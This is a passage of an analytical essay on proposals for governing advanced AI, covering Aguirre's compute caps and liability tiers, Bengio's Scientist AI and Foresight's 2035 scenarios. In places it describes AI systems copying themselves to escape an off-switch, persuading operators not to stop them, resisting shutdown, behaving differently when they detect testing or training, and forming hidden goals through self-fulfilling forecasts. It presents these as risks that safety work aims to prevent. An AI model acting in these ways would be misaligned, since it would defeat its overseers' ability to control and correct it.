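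They suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves problems in many fields that none of its members can solve alone. Monitors could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data. The proposed safeguards come largely from financial markets. Every agent would have a registered legal owner and might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose for harmful behaviour. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the network when activity rose too sharply. Agents that run code couldn't directly call agents with access to sensitive data.

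Tomašev and colleagues concede that there may be too many outputs for people to check, and that careful agents may lose business to cheaper, careless ones. But they think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of one model. This supports Drexler's preference for separate services if someone monitors those messages.

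If a law only requires each model to be tested before release, regulators could miss a patchwork, because the network may become general when somebody connects models that have already passed. Aguirre's test has a similar problem if capability, generality and autonomy are spread over several systems. Regulators would have to test combinations of services too. In the hospital project, they would need to approve the whole collection and test it again whenever the developers replaced the coordinator.

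## Aguirre's programme for building tools and closing the way to AGI

Drexler gave no reason to stop improving his AI services before they became superintelligent together, but Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, gives one and proposes where to stop. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out rules to keep companies from building AGI or superintelligence, then describes what he would like them to build. Few supporters of a ceiling on AI capability have written as much about both the rules and what to build instead.

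Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, even one whose developers had told it to obey. He compares its owner to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws might require the managers to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't follow their work or stop them changing the bylaws. He also makes a more formal argument from Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. In his paraphrase, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom.

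Aguirre says his conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact", though he admits that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics. Taken alone, the law seems to rule out too much, since shareholders can't follow most of what a large company does but can still replace the board when profits fall. That works partly because directors are people, whom lawyers can understand and courts can punish. It is unclear whether such coarse control would still work on something far cleverer than any lawyer or judge.

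### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and assesses each property separately. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

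He argues that systems strong in all three properties are the most dangerous, because only that combination lets a machine replace a person outright. The number of properties in which a system is strong determines its risk tier. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before his essay, uses the same test.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, outperforms any human at its one task but has little generality or autonomy, so it belongs in tier 1. An auction-bidding bot is in tier 1 because it acts autonomously but only bids, and it isn't especially intelligent. GPT-4 is also in tier 1, since generality is its only strong property. OpenAI's o3 is in tier 2 because it is general and could answer science questions at PhD level.

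No system was clearly in tier 3 when Aguirre wrote. Some probably are now by his definitions, since the strongest agents can complete software tasks that take experts many hours, and users often let them work without approving each step. It is less certain that they match experts across a broad enough range of other work.

The test is most useful if developers can limit one property while raising the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can consider separately from capability. It suggests that an outside body could certify how autonomously an agent behaves. Aguirre is less confident, conceding in a footnote that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training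 such systems to plan badly, or to avoid questions about what action to take.

### Counting and capping computation

Aguirre proposes that a standards body define a method for counting all the operations used to train and run a system. Developers would have to report any system that exceeds 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ operations per second in use. At first they could submit good-faith estimates every quarter, but eventually each output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the computing that went into it. In early 2025, a cluster of about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10¹⁸ operations per second and would have taken about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

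Governments would also set hard caps of 10²⁷ total operations for any output and 10²⁰ operations per second. The first cap is about fifty times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and Aguirre believed no existing system had reached it. Sanders and Casar would pause development at 10²⁵ operations, a level at which Aguirre asks only for a report.

The speed cap of 10²⁰ operations per second is meant to stop systems from running too fast for people to follow. By Aguirre's estimates, the original GPT-4 needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to match the speed of human thought, so the cap would let it run about 30,000 times faster than that. But o3 probably used so much computing on some abstract puzzles that it would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second, the entire cap, to work at a person's speed.

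His counting rules close some loopholes. A company might train a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations and use its answers to train a smaller one with another 2 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the cap, but the smaller model's total includes both runs and exceeds it. The same rule deals with part of the problem that Drexler's services pose for compute thresholds, because it adds up the computation used by every service that contributes to an answer.

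However, the count restarts whenever a person makes a significant change to the material. In the hospital project, managers who revised the specification would reset the count for everything that followed. This gives companies a reason to involve people, but also to employ someone to make token edits, so the rule's effect would depend largely on how regulators defined "significant".

Aguirre would enforce the caps through the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Clusters above 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor could check where a chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit cluster size.

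The United States would start by asking companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and other chip-making countries. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor computing and could raise or lower the caps.

Critics of such plans worry about privacy and state power. Aguirre replies that the governor would see how much computing a cluster does but have no direct access to data or models, and that most people's computers would be unaffected. He concedes that within a country this looks much like nationalising computation, but he prefers that to a government merging with the companies that own the most powerful AI.

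He also admits that the caps would become less effective as algorithms improve. Researchers have found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the strongest AI systems, after five years a developer could do with about 10²⁵ operations what had taken 10²⁷. The agency would then have to cut the cap a hundredfold, to below what GPT-4 used, just to keep capability at the same level. Aguirre thinks even the initial cap is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he relies on other rules for systems below the cap.

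### Making agents cost more than tools

Aguirre thinks liability law could change much faster than the European Union passed its AI Act, which took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He proposes that legislators declare it abnormally dangerous to create or operate a highly capable, general and autonomous system, and hold companies liable for the harm it does, as courts already do with companies that transport explosives.

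This liability would be strict, so victims would have to prove that the system harmed them but not that anyone was careless. It would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

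"Safe harbours" would let developers return to ordinary liability, where victims have to prove fault. Developers would have to convince a government agency or an accredited auditor that their system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable. A small system would qualify on its computing alone if it fell below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

For example, a developer with a highly capable general model could sell it as an agent that runs a client's whole finance department, or as an assistant whose proposals the client's staff approve. In the invented figures below, victims prove fault in one case out of five.

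| | Agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before damages | $10 million | $8 million |
| Yearly chance of a $500 million accident | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected profit under ordinary liability | $9 million | $7.8 million |
| Expected profit under Aguirre's rules | $5 million | $7.8 million |

Ordinary liability makes the agent more profitable for the developer to sell. Aguirre's rules favour the assistant instead, because the developer pays for every accident the agent causes but pays for the assistant's accidents only when victims can blame them on somebody. Aguirre hopes this will overcome the commercial pressure towards agents, which Branwen described. The developer could also keep the agent but make it narrow, for example by selling one that only chases unpaid invoices.

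The example assumes that the assistant counts as passive. Under Aguirre's definition, a system is passive only if it has very little ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. An assistant that is just the agent with its permissions switched off would probably not qualify, since a programmer could switch them on again. The developer might have to train a different model that is bad at acting alone, and its customers might find that model less useful.

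Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company owns. A company worth $5 billion has no more to lose from an accident that costs $500 billion than from one that costs $5 billion, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He wants regulators to handle those risks through licensing. Most licences would require a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its use.

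| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk and controllability, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
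| 4 | Any system above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's slogan is to close the gates to AGI, but his programme would let a company build AGI in tier 3 if it could show that people would stay in control. He hopes companies won't try until they can show this. The programme prohibits only tier 4 systems outright, and countries could lift that ban by international agreement.

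The test misses some dangerous narrow systems. An expert virology system would be in tier 1, alongside AlphaFold, even if it could help somebody design a pandemic. Aguirre would move especially risky uses into a higher tier. This is sensible, but regulators would then have to judge a system's subject matter as well as count its properties. He would not exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because he assumes that users will remove any safeguards they can.

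### What he would build

The chapter *Engineering the future* in *Keep the Future Human* describes the AI that these rules would allow, which isn't limited to narrow AI. Aguirre suggests that a developer could spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a few specialities, which would produce superhuman skill in those fields and nearly human ability elsewhere. He uses self-driving cars to show why some general knowledge is useful, since their task is narrow but they need to understand a great deal about the world to do it safely.

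For harder work, Aguirre would combine such models with ordinary software in composite systems. He cites Drexler's AI services as a developed version of the idea. In drug research, for example, a general model might read scientific papers and a specialised one might predict how a molecule binds to a protein. A conventional program could then reject anything on a list of known poisons, and a chemist would decide what to make. The inner workings of the AI models might be impossible to inspect, but none of the models would be close to AGI, and people could read the messages that pass between them.

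The composite could still be very general and capable. Aguirre accepts this as long as people strictly control it. He argues that compute caps would make the modular approach more competitive by ruling out the largest single models. Tomašev and colleagues fear that this arrangement could turn into a patchwork AGI.

He also wants AI assistants to have a fiduciary duty to their users, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. If a user asked about mortgages, the assistant could not steer her towards a bank that paid the assistant's developer. Governments and non-profits would build some of these systems. Aguirre suggests spreading the income from AI more widely by paying people for the data that companies train on, or by having governments buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public.

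Aguirre proposes an Apollo programme for trustworthy AI instead of the "Manhattan Project" that some people in Washington had called for to build AGI before China. The government would pay for security features on chips, methods of proving that an AI system has a working off-switch, and a national effort to rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure. It would also fund the use of AI in science through the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

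In his chapter, Aguirre compares these tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not in the way a pet tiger is. His answer to whether people can manage them is "a clear...maybe". Criminals could use them to design weapons, and companies to manipulate customers. He expects them to displace a great many workers over several years even if nobody builds AGI, and thinks some form of universal basic income or assets will probably be necessary.

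### How far proof reaches

Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already work this way in fields like aviation, where they can combine the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to estimate the risk of a crash. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network, the kind of system behind nearly all modern AI, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that don't have separate, identifiable functions.

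Testing can put a number on how often a system fails, but to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million independent trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the result is invalid if the system recognises a test and behaves differently. Testing is therefore unlikely to be enough for severe but rare failures.

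Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can fill the gap. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove that it will do it for every possible input. He says this works now for quite short programs and simple properties, which is roughly right, though the programs need not be tiny. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took them around 20 person-years.

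It is harder to prove properties of neural networks. In 2017 Stanford researchers proved several properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Newer methods work on much larger networks, but they mostly prove limited claims, such as that slight noise in a photograph won't change the label a network gives it. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of "harmful advice" that a proof could use.

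An off-switch illustrates the uses and limits of proof. Engineers could probably prove that, if the hardware works as assumed, a small control program cuts the power to a group of chips whenever it receives a valid stop signal. The proof would not rule out that the AI system had already copied itself to another data centre or persuaded the operator not to send the signal. To rule these out by proof, the engineers would need a mathematical model of computer networks and human behaviour as well as of the AI system.

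The Future of Life Institute asks for something similar in its version of the tiers. Before releasing a tier 3 system, a company would have to prove mathematically that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute suggests having AI write ordinary, checkable code that does what a neural network has learned to do, so that nobody has to verify the network itself. A month later, Aguirre asked for a safety case in tier 3 but did not require formal proof. His version is more achievable, but it leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

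AI systems have become much better at writing proofs since then, so the labour is a smaller obstacle than it was for seL4, but specifying exactly what has to be proved is still difficult. For now, formal proof could make the software around an AI system much more secure, but it can't provide the guarantee of control that tier 3 would require.

### The cost of waiting

Aguirre tells people who fear losing the benefits of AGI that "we may lose surprisingly little". In his chapter on tools, he argues that people have barely begun to use the systems they have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. Some of the best scientific systems are also far below the caps on computing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4.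 Aguirre also says nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial physicist, because there are plenty of human physicists who could use better tools.

None of this shows how large the loss would be. Webb was giving an opinion, and AlphaFold's success doesn't show that small systems will solve other problems in medicine. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases will take longer under his programme and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that cures would be little use to people caught in a war or a social collapse that AI had caused.

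He also regards waiting as reversible. If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". A disaster caused by rushing could be permanent. Aguirre therefore supports delay, though he sets no date and allows that a safe version may never exist.

About 60 million people die each year, so "almost everyone" leaves out some 600 million who would die during a ten-year delay. Many of them would have died anyway, because new treatments take time to test and distribute, but a patient with an incurable illness has good reason to judge the wait differently from a healthy 20-year-old. The argument for waiting is much stronger if rushing carries a substantial risk of killing everybody, as Aguirre believes, though many of his critics disagree.

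Another objection is that a country with strict rules would fall behind its rivals. The Future of Life Institute replies that the lead would be worth very little, because an uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any adversary could. That should persuade a government that already thinks AGI is uncontrollable, but it gives a government that expects to control AGI no reason to hold back, and that government may worry more about a rival building it first.

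The Institute responds to people who think AGI is inevitable by pointing out that countries have banned human cloning and biological weapons. The biological weapons ban is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention. Compliance with Aguirre's programme would be easier to monitor, since a large data centre is harder to hide than a fermentation tank.

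### The Declaration and "A Better Path"

In March 2026 a coalition released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and more than 300 organisations. The declaration repeats the call for a conditional ban in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's copy is marked New Orleans, 26–28 January.

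The signatories also want to ban, at any level of capability, systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless it was obvious that people could control them. This comes close to Aguirre's tier 3, but the signatories give no compute figures and don't use his three-part test.

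The Declaration is milder on liability than his essay. It would hold developers liable for defects, inadequate safety controls and misleading claims about what their systems can do, so a victim might still have to show that something was wrong with the product. It does adopt his idea of loyal assistants, at least for AI that does the work of doctors, lawyers, therapists or financial advisers. It also rules out legal personhood for AI and would bar companies from using AI to avoid responsibility.

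Much of the text covers matters that Aguirre's test barely addresses. It would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and would bar them from exploiting children through emotional attachment. A chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it may be neither very intelligent nor autonomous, so it could fall into his lower tiers and receive little scrutiny.

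A Future of Life Institute survey, *New Poll* (2026), asked 1,004 likely American voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the results that the Declaration's sponsors published, 80% preferred to keep humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until somebody proves it safe. The Institute campaigns for these policies, and the choice it offered did not mention slower cures or lost income, so the results are weak evidence of what voters would give up.

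The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement, which appears with the Declaration. The institute calls work an essential element of human dignity and wants workers to have a say in when and how employers introduce AI. This position is in some tension with Aguirre's programme, in which tools may still displace a great many workers and a basic income would support some of them.

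Opponents have also contested the word "pro-human". *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* argues that people have often flourished by building and experimenting, and that they can govern the tools they create. Aguirre would agree about tools, but he denies that a superhuman autonomous system would be one. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to build AI than about whether people could still govern it above his ceiling.

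In May 2026 Aguirre followed the Declaration with "A Better Path for AI", a series of essays on putting its principles into practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about the series, covers corporate races for people's attention and emotional attachment as well as the races to automate work and build superintelligence. Aguirre's alternative is still purpose-built tools under human control, with limits on who may use them and safeguards outside the AI system.

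Donline (2026), a signatory of the Declaration, posted what appears to be the launch announcement. It lists compute governance, oversight that increases with capability and risk, a description of competitive tool AI, and an "autonomy-responsibility framework" to make controllable tools more profitable than agents. All four have close counterparts in the 2025 essay. The framework's name suggests that a company's responsibility would rise with its system's autonomy. Under Aguirre's earlier rules, a self-driving car and a highly capable general system that only answers questions could both qualify for a safe harbour. If autonomy alone sets the level of responsibility, the car's manufacturer would bear more than the general system's developer.

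## Bengio's Scientist AI, designed to answer without acting

Aguirre would exempt passive systems from his strictest liability rules, and Karnofsky hoped for a tool that could out-think people but leave the decisions to them. Neither worked out how to train such a system without giving it goals. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed both the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, proposed a method with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They call the resulting system Scientist AI. It would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

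Bengio and his coauthors think a system needs three properties to escape human control. The first is intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge. The second is "affordances", the actions open to it. The third is goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. It could be as general as the largest language models, so it isn't narrow AI.

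Ordinary language models are a poor starting point for Scientist AI because they learn to predict what people write, and people usually write with some aim. A model that continues a blackmailer's letter convincingly has to imitate a blackmailer. Bengio's team would therefore label nearly every text as something a particular source said. "A 1950s advertisement said this cigarette soothes the throat" can be true even if the cigarette doesn't. The system would have to explain why the advertisement appeared, perhaps because the claim is true or because the company wanted to sell cigarettes. Users would then ask whether cigarettes soothe the throat rather than what an advertisement would say about them.

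*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this labelling has to achieve but doesn't yet provide an algorithm that does it.

### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each a probability, which depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The 2025 paper explains this without equations, but in symbols it is

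P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*), summed over all theories *T*.

For each theory, the formula multiplies the probability of answer *Y* to question *X* under that theory by the theory's probability given the data *D*, then adds up the results.

Suppose doctors want to know whether twice the usual dose of a new drug would damage a patient's liver. After some animal tests, two theories remain. Either the liver clears the drug harmlessly, or it turns the drug into a toxic substance that builds up. The first theory is one bit shorter, so it starts with twice the weight. But the animal results had a probability of 0.3 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second, so the weights after the tests are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

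| | Harmless clearance | Toxic build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the data | 60% | 40% |
| Risk of liver damage if the theory is true | 1% | 60% |
| Contribution to the average | 0.6% | 24% |

The average risk is 24.6%. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 1%, ignoring the 40% chance that the theory is wrong. If the hospital's limit is 10%, that system would allow the dose even though the average risk is above the limit.

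Ordinary training can easily produce the second kind of answer. Several explanations often fit the data equally well, and training doesn't penalize a network for putting all its confidence in one of them. Averaging still gives a precise answer when the theories agree. If both theories put the risk of the usual dose at 1%, the average is also 1%.

The average can only include theories the system has found. If the real danger is a reaction with a common painkiller, which neither theory mentions, 24.6% may be as misleading as 1%. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system with every existing scientific theory, which at least stops it from overlooking what people already know.

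### Research, supervision and stronger AI

In research, Scientist AI would suggest the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty the most, and people would carry them out. For the drug, it could suggest a blood test for the toxic substance. If the second theory predicted a positive result 90% of the time and the first predicted one 10% of the time, a positive result would raise the estimated risk to about 52%, and a negative one would lower it to about 5%. A test for which both theories predicted the same result wouldn't help the doctors tell which was right.

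Most research stays within one field, so Bengio's team thinks specialised versions derived from a general Scientist AI might often be enough. This use of Scientist AI best fits a future of powerful narrow AI.

The second use is to supervise agents that other people build. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, considering every plausible interpretation of the safety rules. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The surrounding software compares the predicted consequences with set limits, then lets the agent proceed, requires more checks or a person's approval, or switches to a safer action. People tend to approve almost everything an agent requests, and this could help because they would only have to review the doubtful cases.

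Bengio's 2025 paper says such a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anybody would then use the untrusted agent, since Scientist AI would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run. The paper also argues, based on its mathematical results, that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. Bengio's team designed the guard partly because they expect companies to build agents anyway. That is a good reason to have a guard, but it doesn't explain why a company that could use either system would choose the agent.

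The third use is to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. Bengio's team would not trust an existing agent with this work, because it might hide a design flaw that served its own ends. They think humanity may need a safe superintelligence to defend itself against a rogue one. In a post introducing the paper, also titled *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they say Scientist AI "aims to be the foundation for safe superintelligence".

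So Scientist AI could lead to superintelligence as well as substitute for it. People who want to renounce superintelligence permanently would have good reason to oppose the third use, while people who want to delay it could see this use as the research the delay is for. Bengio's position looks closer to delay. He wants companies, governments and AI lab employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

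The proposed laws could also stop Bengio's project. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that he told the Guardian he hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to train Scientist AI at the scale of the strongest current systems. Training at that scale would exceed the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. If the system outperformed everyone at essentially everything, the prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would cover it too.

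### From answers to actions

A short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The program would query Scientist AI about what a skilled fundraiser would do next, send the email described in the answer, include the reply in the next query, and repeat. Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would act to raise money.

Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the risk of harm is too high. They add that technical solutions alone can't deal with such misuse, so governments would need laws and treaties as well.

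In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that some tasks require agency, but want developers to put it in separate code that people can inspect. A goal written in a program is much easier to find than one spread across billions of numbers in a neural network. But anyone with their own copy of Scientist AI could write a different program without the guard. That might disqualify Scientist AI from Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems.

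### Whether a predictor stays free of goals

Scientist AI might also acquire goals without anyone adding a program. Its answers affect the world because people act on them. If developers rewarded it for being accurate over many years, it might do better by giving answers that make people more predictable.

Some forecasts make themselves true. If a trusted system puts the chance of a run on a bank at 95%, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause one. If it puts the chance at 2%, they may leave their money where it is. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so a system with even a slight preference about what happens to the bank could choose the forecast that made its preferred outcome more likely.

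The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the system's influence, but the forecast may be wrong once the bank's customers read it. In 2026 the team proposed that the surrounding software choose between self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that would stay accurate after people read them, by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the less harmful one.

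The main protection is what the team calls "consequence-invariant" training. Developers would fix the data in advance and never reward or select a version of the system because of what its answers had caused. They could add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records. The system could still predict what its answers would lead to, but training would give it no reason to prefer one result to another.

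In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues argue that hidden goals would make a theory longer, which would lower its starting weight. Ten extra bits of instructions would cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. But this penalty applies to the theories the system considers, and a goal could instead arise in the network that does the calculations.

The 2026 paper deals with that possibility more directly. It groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

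P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a system trying to cause a disaster would have to give false answers to many safety questions and keep them consistent. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training favours such a pattern.

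The argument depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are really small, and the paper gives no measurements of either for a real system. It concedes that *R* could be larger if the false answers barely affected the training score. Outsiders testing the finished system would also struggle to confirm that its training was consequence-invariant. Some of the network's knowledge might never appear in the statements it gives as reasons.

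The bound covers only disasters that need large or coordinated errors. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts and groups of predictors that interact. It also measures danger by the best estimate the data support, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal. The paper makes a reasonable case that this training is less likely to produce hidden goals than rewarding a system for results in the world, but that falls well short of the guarantee of control that Aguirre wants for the most dangerous systems.

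### Too many theories, and faster rivals

No computer could do the averaging exactly for a realistic question. If the answer depends on 100 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to consider, before counting the rival theories. Bengio's team would instead train a neural network to approximate the result. They can train it on examples generated by the world model, so the supply of real data need not limit its training. In theory, its answers approach the correct probabilities as developers add computing power.

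This shows little about how good the answers would be with the computing anyone can afford. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI systems. To handle approximation errors, the team proposes to estimate their size, set stricter limits and withhold doubtful answers. But this caution can make the system useless. If its estimates could be wrong by ten percentage points, a hospital with a 10% limit would have to reject every dose.

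Companies may also prefer agents because agents get more done, as Branwen argued. Bengio and colleagues reply that the software around Scientist AI could search databases and run simulations, then give it the results as evidence. But developers must not train the predictor on how well its actions work out in the world. Developers of ordinary models can train this way, and they have made large gains in programming and reasoning through trial and error. Scientist AI may therefore compete better at judging a drug or an engineering plan than at carrying out a weeks-long project.

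Bengio argues that we can get AI's benefits without building agents, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. But he acknowledges in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) that most leading companies favour agents because they want quick profits and lower costs. Unless a law or liability rule changes that, companies seem more likely to use Scientist AI to supervise agents than to replace them.

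### LawZero's work so far

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. It started with just over a dozen researchers and about $30 million, a small sum compared with the budgets of the companies building agents. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute and the Gates Foundation.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune he was now very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. Infobae reports that he credited a new line of work rather than a single discovery. LawZero announced the formal safety argument on July 2. At the end of that month, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero. LawZero (2026) said the donation would be essential for training and evaluating "core components" of Scientist AI at scale.

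LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not on a Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some of the signals or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes blank out signals during training, so a model might notice that it is being trained and behave differently, which would make safety tests harder to trust.

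The full design requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit human drives from an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper suggests a cheaper preliminary test: retraining an existing model with the new method and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. The paper reports no such test.

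## Two scenarios for 2035: controllable tools and defensive technology

Aguirre and Bengio spent little time on how people would live with Aguirre's rules or Bengio's machine. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers tried to picture this in two scenarios for 2035, published in 2025 as the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*. Foresight is a non-profit that Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. In the "Tool AI" scenario, advanced systems that people can control, many of them narrow, deliver much of what people hoped for from AGI. The other scenario follows d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's name for speeding up defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

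Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts, wrote both reports and revised them over several rounds of comments. Thirteen people contributed to each scenario, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek for tool AI, and Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl for d/acc. The Foresight Institute says these contributors don't necessarily endorse the scenarios. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, it describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism rather than predictions.

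Nearly all the interviewees preferred a tool AI future, "at least for the near term". This is weak evidence of what experts in general think, since Aguirre and perhaps others already favoured it. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post replied that only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents in a survey the commenter ran on the same forum, though the question implied a permanent ban. Erkers answered that her interviewees mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would let humanity build AGI later, when it was better prepared.

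### Living with tools

In the tool scenario, AI systems speed up work, but people make the decisions. In a clinic, a program might read a scan and list three possible diagnoses, and a doctor would choose between them and be responsible for the choice. A school might use a program to find out which kind of fraction a pupil keeps getting wrong, but a teacher would decide how to help. A finance ministry could test 50 versions of a tax on a simulated economy, but ministers would have to pick one and defend it in parliament.

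People can keep the final say in all these places and still lose their jobs. If programs do most of the analysis, a bank needs fewer analysts, even if each remaining analyst approves every decision. To make up for lost wages, Petrini and Erkers, like Aguirre, propose paying citizens dividends from AI. Their national and regional "capital dividend funds" would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses similar proposals under names such as "citizens' equity".

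The funds would have to be enormous to replace wages. If an American fund owned $2 trillion of AI shares and paid out 3% a year, each of the country's roughly 340 million residents would receive about $175 a year. At the same rate, paying everyone $12,000 a year would take about $136 trillion of shares, more than the whole American stock market is worth. Such funds could supplement incomes fairly soon, but could replace wages only after decades of extraordinary growth.

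The reader who mentioned the survey was more hopeful about wages, arguing that if AI automates office work, demand for physical work should rise and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots can do nearly all of it. But the scenario already includes robot fleets that the funds can own, so this relief might not last long. Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would still be a problem.

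### Buterin's case for building defences first

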